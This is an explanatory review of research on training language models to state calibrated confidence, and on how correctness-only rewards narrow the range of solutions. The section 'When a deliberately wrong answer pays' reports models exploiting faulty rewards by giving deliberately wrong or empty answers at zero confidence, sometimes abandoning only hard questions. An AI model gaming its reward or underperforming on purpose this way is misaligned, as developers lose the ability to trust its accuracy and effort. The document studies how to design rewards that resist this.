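RLCR can learn from groups of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong. Eight wrong answers with different stated confidences earn different rewards, and the update favours the less confident ones. Damani and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because they thought keeping the size of the reward differences might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

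### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. A further reward term enforced this format.

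The experiments compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with a setup that uses more compute, in which a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. They tested all three on HotpotQA and on six datasets outside the training data, including SimpleQA, GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
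|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Outside the training data, correctness-only training made calibration worse than in the untrained model, while RLCR roughly halved the error, to 0.21. That is still large, because it means confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average.

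RLCR's results on the other measures are weaker. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 a model would get by always stating its average accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for correctness-only training. RLCR therefore taught the model more about how often it is right overall than about which of its answers are wrong.

On CommonsenseQA, where every method was about 90% accurate, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it stated 85–100% confidence on everything. Testing it only on that dataset would not have revealed its poor calibration on other datasets.

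Training on mathematics gave a similar result. On three sets of problems, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, against 72.9% for correctness-only training, and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that error and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On datasets outside mathematics, RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate than correctness-only training. After training on HotpotQA, it had been 2.3 points more accurate on other datasets, so the reward has no consistent effect on accuracy outside the training domain.

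The benefit also varied with the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B, which could answer 61% of the questions before training, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Accurate confidence can also help a model choose between answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that weighting each vote by its stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the model's confidences were often incoherent, adding up to more than 1 across mutually exclusive answers.

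### Separating the reward from the prompt

RLCR changes the reward used in ordinary training and has the model write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by testing both the RLCR model and the ordinarily trained model with and without the written analysis.

| Reward in training | Written analysis at test time | HotpotQA calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
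|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped on HotpotQA and more than doubled the length of its answers. The RLCR model stayed much better calibrated even without the analysis, and its answers were close to the ordinary length. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward from that of the analysis, because the RLCR model had still practised writing the analysis during training.

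In mathematics, the analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, training the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. This version had the best calibration, with errors of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

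The researchers read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit, which the researchers attribute to long training on mathematics, though they had first suspected that the model had forgotten what it knew.

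### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

RLCR's guarantee depends on the balance between its two terms. If log loss replaces the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the reward is correctness minus log loss, a model that has probability p of answering correctly and reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of about −0.30 at p = 0.2. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which incurs no loss and gets a reward of 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier term creates the same incentive, since the expected reward is then p − 2p(1 − p), or −0.12 at p = 0.2. If the reward contains only the Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always scores at least as well as an honest attempt.

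Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model with the Brier term alone. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero and its calibration became perfect, as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the confidence, and left the reasoning and answer out of the update, accuracy held at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

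Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this exploit. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three conditions:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c at every confidence between 0 and 1.
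- This common ratio is never positive. (If it is always negative, honest confidence is the only optimum.)
- At the lowest confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The equality comes from setting the slope of the expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), to zero at c = p. The sign condition makes that point a maximum and also means that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases. The remaining condition ensures that the reward favors accuracy. For an honest model, the expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so an answer more likely to be correct earns a higher expected reward as long as f is above g. Because the gap never narrows as confidence rises, checking that f is above g at the lowest confidence is enough.

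A quick test for any proposed reward that already favours honest confidence is whether a correct answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0. With the Brier weight doubled, the reward fails, because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. Log loss also fails, because the correct answer's reward falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The correctness-only reward passes, but only in a weak sense, because every stated confidence earns the same.

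Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for a chosen abstention threshold. Averaging those penalties over many thresholds always gives a non-hackable confidence reward. RLCR weights each threshold t by 2(1 − t) in this average, so it in effect trains a model for all thresholds at once, with more weight on the lower ones.

To see whether models find the exploit in practice, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. They split the test questions by difficulty. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

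| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with Brier weight doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

On DeepMath, both faulty rewards led the model to give up completely. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier weight reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This selective giving up is more dangerous than a complete collapse because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model abandons the hardest questions. On Big-Math and the original HotpotQA, doubling the weight did almost no harm.

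The formulas suggest why the damage varied. With the doubled Brier weight, an attempt with accurately stated confidence earns more than 0 on average only if its chance of success is above 50%. With log loss, the figure is about 65%. The faulty rewards therefore favor abstaining below thresholds that nobody chose. Consistent with this, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a developer who wanted abstentions might welcome.

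Damani and colleagues had found less reason to worry about log loss. In a toy task of predicting random draws, log loss reduced accuracy to zero, while RLCR scored 34.4%. But on HotpotQA, the log-loss model reached 59.5%, only 2.6 points below RLCR, and they saw no sign of hacking. Their model was larger than Tan and colleagues' (7 billion parameters against 3 billion). Their HotpotQA test questions also came with all the necessary paragraphs, so a model that had given up only on questions with missing paragraphs could still have scored well.

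Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One of Tan and colleagues' non-hackable rewards, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath questions, 20 points below correctness-only training. Tan and colleagues omit this case when they conclude that non-hackable rewards gave largely similar accuracy. For small p, the hybrid gives an honest answer about half the reward that RLCR does, and this weak incentive to improve on difficult questions may partly explain the low accuracy. Conversely, log loss with a weight of about 0.19 fails the test only for confidences below 1 in 203, and it did no visible damage.

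### Confidence that training can't shift

Even a sound reward can reinforce only the confidence values that a model outputs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly use a few values at first, and continue to do so throughout reinforcement learning despite rewards that penalise miscalibration. If every rollout in a group has a stated confidence of 90%, the group provides no evidence that 40% would have scored better. Gao and colleagues had the same problem once their model had stopped abstaining.

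That paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model learns suitable confidence levels from both correct and incorrect responses, but learns to imitate the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones. It can therefore learn to express low confidence without learning to make mistakes. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration for five confidence rewards without reducing accuracy, unlike Damani and colleagues' warm-up.

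*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. Qwen3-14B stated a confidence near 0.9 for almost every answer on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.178 on the factual questions of TriviaQA. Xi and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer would be right from the activations just before it. The probe's calibration error was 0.015, so the activations contained much better information about the model's reliability than its stated confidence did.

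To get this information into the text, they replaced the confidences in the model's own responses with the probe's estimates and fine-tuned a base model on the result. Without reinforcement learning, this reduced the calibration error to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other factual datasets. However, a consistent error looks much like knowledge in the model's internal states as well as in its text. When the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the multiple-choice options, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

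### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, published in October, asks the model for two numbers: its confidence in the answer, a, and its confidence that the reasoning is sound, s. It starts from the RLCR reward for a and subtracts

- λ₁(a − s)² if the answer is correct, and
- λ₂s² if the answer is wrong,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer sets. A correct answer thus earns most when the model is equally confident in its reasoning, and a wrong one costs extra if the model thought its reasoning was sound. No one checks the reasoning itself. The reward depends only on the final answer and the two stated numbers.

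Lee and Lee trained on Big-Math and tested on six mathematics benchmarks and six others:

| Model and reward | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
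| Llama-8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

The Llama model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. RLCR lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 7.4 points, far more than in Damani and colleagues' experiments. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss, but correctness-only training still gave the highest accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy in mathematics was similar across the three methods, at 66.6% for correctness-only training, 66.0% for RLCR and 66.1% for RL-ARC.

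RL-ARC gives up the property that made RLCR attractive in theory, which is that expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p. When both of RL-ARC's weights are positive, the best stated confidence is somewhat below p. If both weights are 1 and p is 0.5, for example, it is 0.4. Since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, a reward that favours understatement could improve measured calibration there. Understatement can't fully explain RL-ARC's calibration, though, because the penalty on wrong answers leaves the optimum at p when used alone, and in Lee and Lee's ablation it gave a slightly lower calibration error (0.15) than the full method (0.16).

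The AUROC figures are a reason for more caution. Outside mathematics, RL-ARC with Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54, the same as RLCR and barely better than chance. The model had learned to be less confident overall, which reduced its calibration error, but its confidence barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC did better, scoring 0.69 against RLCR's 0.66.

### Putting the confidence target in the prompt

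Users still have to decide what to do with a stated confidence. Wu and colleagues let the user set the threshold in the prompt, but it had almost no effect on their model's behavior, which they attributed to noise from training on many thresholds at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

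Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 at a target t of 0.1 and 9 at t = 0.9. Yet in a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering at either target. The target can still affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups in He and colleagues' training runs contained all three.

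Their method, RLEC, still subtracts the mean but omits the division. The advantage of abstaining in that group is then 0.056 at t = 0.1 and 4.5 at t = 0.9. However, the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high t can dominate the update. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which doesn't change the threshold for answering. It raises b from 0 to 1 during training to get a strong signal early and stability later.

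The resulting Qwen3-4B model did respond to the target. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks went from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered went from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% that the strictest target requires. When He and colleagues restored the division, the abstention rates for different targets became nearly identical again.

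They also compared RLEC with RLCR, counting an RLCR answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the target. The shortfall below is the average amount by which accuracy missed the target. For a target t, the score is 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9.

| Model and reward | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score |
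|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B, correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC did better on both measures with the larger model. With the smaller model, RLCR had the higher score, and its large shortfall may be an artefact. The shortfall is exactly 0.090 on several benchmarks, including one where the model was 93% accurate. The formula gives this value if the model never states a confidence of 0.9 or more, because the model then answers nothing at the strictest target and the calculation treats its accuracy there as zero.

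RLEC allows finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so targets of 0.72 and 0.78 had the same effect. RLEC's abstention rate on competition mathematics rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01. However, when the two 30-billion-parameter models answered equally often, they made about the same number of errors. RLEC's advantage is therefore mainly that it follows the requested target more closely, since it is no better at recognising which answers are wrong.

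Neither method worked well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly. It scored −0.13 with RLEC and −0.31 with RLCR, both below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

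## Why correctness-only training narrows the range of solutions

Most problems in mathematics and programming have several correct solutions, and training with a correctness-only reward tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few of them. Researchers call this diversity collapse. Typically, pass@1 rises during training while pass@k at large k falls, sometimes below its value before training.

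### How sampling breaks a tie

The expected reward on a question is the chance of a correct answer, so a model that always uses one correct method scores 1, and so does a model that uses ten correct methods equally often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, May 2026) states as a theorem that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers reaches the maximum expected reward of 1, however it divides that probability among them.

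The objective therefore gives a model no reason to narrow. The cause, according to Lochab and colleagues, is that the algorithm learns only from the rollouts it happens to draw. In a group of K rollouts, a method with probability π appears Kπ times on average. Every correct rollout gets the same advantage, so a method that is three times as likely gets three times the total reinforcement. For two correct methods with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

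ηA⁺K(π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The change is positive whenever π₁ is larger than π₂, so a lead tends to grow.

Suppose a model solves a question by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and gives one wrong answer in the remaining 20%. A group of ten rollouts contains six, two and two of these on average. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) change by +0.3 for A, +0.1 for B and −0.4 for the wrong answer. Repeating the calculation with the average counts each time gives these probabilities:

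| Updates | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 69.5% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 79.9% | 15.5% | 4.7% | 5.2 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but B's probability falls from the first update onward, even though B is correct and every update raises its logit. B's probability falls because the algorithm raises A's logit more and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

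Lochab and colleagues' further claim that the drift speeds up as the gap widens is true only if the advantage stays fixed. Under GRPO, A⁺ shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In this example, it falls from 0.50 in the first update to 0.28 in the third, and the logarithm of the ratio grows by slightly less with each update.

A method becomes hard to recover when its probability falls well below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts in a group. With eight rollouts, a method with a probability of 1% has only a 7.7% chance of appearing in a group. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement, and the methods that do appear gain probability at its expense. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible, though the method could still recover if it were sampled by chance.

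One test of this mechanism used a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that every probability could be calculated exactly. It measured spread by entropy, which is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when the outputs share it equally. When the correct outputs started in a ratio of 4:2:1, the one that began as most likely dominated after 300 GRPO updates in all five runs, and the entropy among correct outputs was about 16% of its maximum. When they started at 1.5:1.2:1, it ended at about 32%. Even when they started exactly equal, one output came to dominate in every run, because chance differences in the early samples gave it a lead that training then amplified. The same output dominated in three of the five runs, and each of the other two dominated in one.

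### What a penalty for drifting selects

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also published in May, starts from the same tie. With at least two correct answers there are infinitely many ways to divide the probability between them, and all of them are equally good under a binary reward. The tie disappears if the objective includes the optional penalty for drifting from the original model:

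expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ original model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. For any β above zero, there is a single best policy, found by multiplying the original probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Every correct answer gets the same factor, so the correct answers keep their original proportions. In the example above, A would stay three times as likely as B. With β at 0.5, the probabilities would be 72.5% for A, 24.2% for B and 3.3% for the wrong answer. As β approaches zero, they approach 75%, 25% and 0%, the same probabilities as the original model would give with its wrong answers filtered out. Lochab and colleagues prefer to break the tie by giving every correct method an equal share, which would mean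 50% each.

In practice, a model may end up far from the filtered distribution. Dymetman argues that language models often can't represent it, because it requires coordinated choices across a whole response, whereas memorising one correct response is easy. When β is small, even a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favours policies that are easy to make accurate.

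Dymetman demonstrates this with a model that writes three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, which is true of nine of the 27 sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its third choice can't depend directly on the first token. At β = 0.2, 97% of its probability was on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the first token. The filtered distribution would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97% of the model's probability.

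The model's short memory doesn't explain the final narrowing from three sequences to one. A model that picks any first token and repeats it is always correct, and it stays closer to the original than a model that writes only 000, so it scores higher on the penalised objective. The optimiser must have settled on an inferior solution. Dymetman reports that gradient ascent also collapses at small β when the model can represent the filtered distribution. The collapse also made the model much more accurate. The version of the limited model that best covered the filtered distribution, by one standard measure, was correct only about 39% of the time.

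### Trained models against their base models

Concentrating on method A can't by itself reduce pass@k on the same question, because pass@k depends on the total chance of a correct answer, which rises in the example. Any loss has to come from other questions. If a preference for A carries over to a question that only B can solve, the model's chance of success there falls. A drop from 20% to 1% would reduce pass@8 from 83% to 8%. The theory above treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover this carry-over, but experiments can show whether such losses occur.

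Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS. They compared trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per question. For mathematics, they mainly used public models that other researchers had trained with GRPO and a correctness-only reward, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each trained model and its base received the same prompt, with no worked examples.

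The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on all the mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also trained their own models on 2,000 olympiad problems. Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. They compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by measuring how far each trained model's pass@1 was below the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

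Lucky guesses could inflate these results. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six questions, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results also support this, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

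"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that correctness-only training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME questions that the trained model could solve. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this check covered only two questions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more questions than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

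### Is falling entropy to blame?

A model's entropy usually falls during correctness-only training, so its choice of each token becomes more predictable. To test whether this fully explains the narrowing, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, a sampling setting that evens out the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lost randomness accounts for only part of the narrowing. A model can vary its wording and still use the same method every time.

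An entropy bonus is an imprecise way to widen the range of solutions because it rewards spread over all outputs, including wrong ones. In Lochab and colleagues' toy model, a larger bonus shifted more probability onto wrong outputs. When every rollout in a group is correct, the bonus alone determines the update. Lochab and colleagues also tried four bonus sizes on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the best raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 points, from 81.85% to 82.04%.

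In another test, Yue and colleagues drew 32 rollouts per question in training instead of eight. This improved pass@k slightly, as one would expect if rare methods disappear because training doesn't sample them, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They also tested a drift penalty with β = 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Dymetman's argument explains why such a weak penalty might fail to preserve diversity, but not why it would lower pass@128 compared with no penalty.

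### The case that training does add solutions

Other researchers reject the conclusion that training adds nothing new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite in its title, for training that follows a planned sequence of problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give a detailed reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026). They accept that pass@k falls at large k but argue that the net fall hides real gains.

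They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times with eight rollouts per problem. These are some of the results for GRPO:

| Benchmark and model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, trained | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
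| AIME 2025, trained | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

The base model overtakes the trained one between four and eight attempts on MATH-500, and at about 16 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, and the difference at 256 attempts is two problems.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern as overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on problems after a measure of success has stopped responding. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its slope with respect to p is

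k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. A single success in eight rollouts therefore suggests that further training on the problem can barely improve pass@256. That training can still make the model favor its usual approaches more strongly, which reduces its chances of solving other problems.

To test this, they restricted updates to problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems the model solved more often tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates. This is direct evidence of carry-over between questions, which the single-question theory leaves out.

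It is weaker evidence that the model learned something new. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of producing no success in eight rollouts, although 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. The group of apparently unsolved problems must therefore have included many that were already within reach. Every rollout in these updates was also wrong, so the algorithm could only make sampled errors less likely, and never reinforced a correct answer. (The experiment used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't cancel out equal rewards.)

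Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems during ordinary training. On three held-out benchmarks, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711. Some of these changes are noise, since a model with a small chance of solving a problem may succeed once in one batch of 256 attempts and never in the next. The evidence is much stronger for the losses than for the gains. The trained model solved 21 of the 38 newly solved problems only once, and only three of them five or more times. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times, and a change that large has only about a 3% chance of arising from resampling alone.

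The two groups' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a thousand to one in fifty, Yue and colleagues could say that the solution was already in the base model. Chen and colleagues would probably count it as a gain, because the base model had a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and someone who can make only 50 attempts would see a new ability.

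The effect of longer training is also unclear. In Chen and colleagues' run, increasing training from five passes through the data to 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was answering correctly in at least seven of eight rollouts on 64.3% of its training problems, up from 16.0%. But the run lasted only 140 updates on one small set of problems, compared with 10,400 updates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It shows the harm of repeating problems that a model has mastered, but provides little evidence about long training on a steady supply of harder ones. Yue and colleagues left the question of scale open.

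### Counting solution methods directly

Pass@k measures the range of solutions only indirectly. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) measures it directly with its own benchmark, ModeBench, which has five kinds of task: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, doing algebra, writing Python code and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents, so rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution.

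Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same question represent different solutions:

1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. For the two methods in the earlier example, it falls from 0.38 to 0.27 over the three updates. Unlike pass@k or a count of distinct correct answers, it doesn't rise simply because the model becomes more accurate.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks, repeating every run five times. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In Python, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and after training with Dr. GRPO the number was as low as 22. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore doesn't prevent collapse. In further runs with a smaller model, a stronger drift penalty did preserve more diversity, but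 at the cost of a lower pass@8.

Seven large hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also showed little variety. They answered 99.1% of the questions in the three easier levels correctly, with an average diversity of 0.23. The most diverse model with under two billion parameters scored 0.57, although it answered only 27.3% of its questions. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the graph correctly in all eight attempts at each of 128 problems, but produced only 1.16 different colourings per graph on average. Even 512 attempts at a Python problem found only one to four of several hundred solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, so they could not establish that it caused the low diversity. Other stages of training could have had the same effect.

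### When narrowing matters to a user

Someone who asks a question once and only needs a correct answer, to a sum for example, gains from the higher pass@1 and loses nothing from the narrowing, because the method doesn't matter to them.

Narrowing does more harm when a user can sample many answers and check them easily, for example by running tests on code. Which model is better then depends on the number of attempts. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' trained model is the better choice for four attempts, but the base model is better for 16. Without a reliable checker, however, the base model's rare successes are of little use, because the user can't pick them out from hundreds of wrong answers.

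Variety also matters when circumstances change. Eight copies of one recipe don't help a cook who is missing an ingredient. d'Aliberti and colleagues simulated this by taking eight answers from a model, removing an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checking whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained to retain several solutions were more likely to have a valid alternative. If method A stopped working in the earlier example, the model trained for three updates would succeed 15.5% of the time, compared with 20% before training and 50% under an equal split. Lochab and colleagues prove that an equal split gives the best worst-case protection when a limited number of methods may fail.

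More solutions are not always better. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that an alternative can pass the checker and still be riskier or more expensive. Users who want alternatives can sometimes get them without a new reward by asking two models, because different models tend to converge on different solutions.

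## Rewards for different solutions

A correctness-only reward pays the same for a common method as for a rare one, so a developer who wants to keep the rare one has to reward variety separately. That takes a rule for deciding when rollouts count as different, and something to compare each rollout with. The main methods make these choices:

| Method | What counts as different | What it compares a rollout with |
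|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based exploration, history version | Final answer | All earlier rollouts on the question |
| Outcome-based exploration, batch version | Final answer | The rest of the group |
| Error Diversity Advantage Shaping (EDAS) | Wrong final answer | The group's other wrong rollouts |
| DIVER | Wording or equations | The rest of the group |
| Strategy rarity | Solution strategy, as judged by a language model | The rest of the group |
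| Uniform-Correct penalty | Probability of the response | The group's other correct rollouts |
| Differential smoothing | Probability of the response | Nothing, since it scores each rollout alone |

The choice of rule matters because training reinforces whatever the rule measures. Two solutions can use the same ideas in different words, and very different proofs can end in the same number.

### Counting final answers

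In one problem from the 2026 AIME, the solver must add up all the radii at which a circle around a given point is tangent to a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts from Qwen3-8B and found three common wrong answers, each from a different mistake. The answers 9 and 41 each leave out one radius, and 0 comes from finding one radius and cancelling it against its negative.

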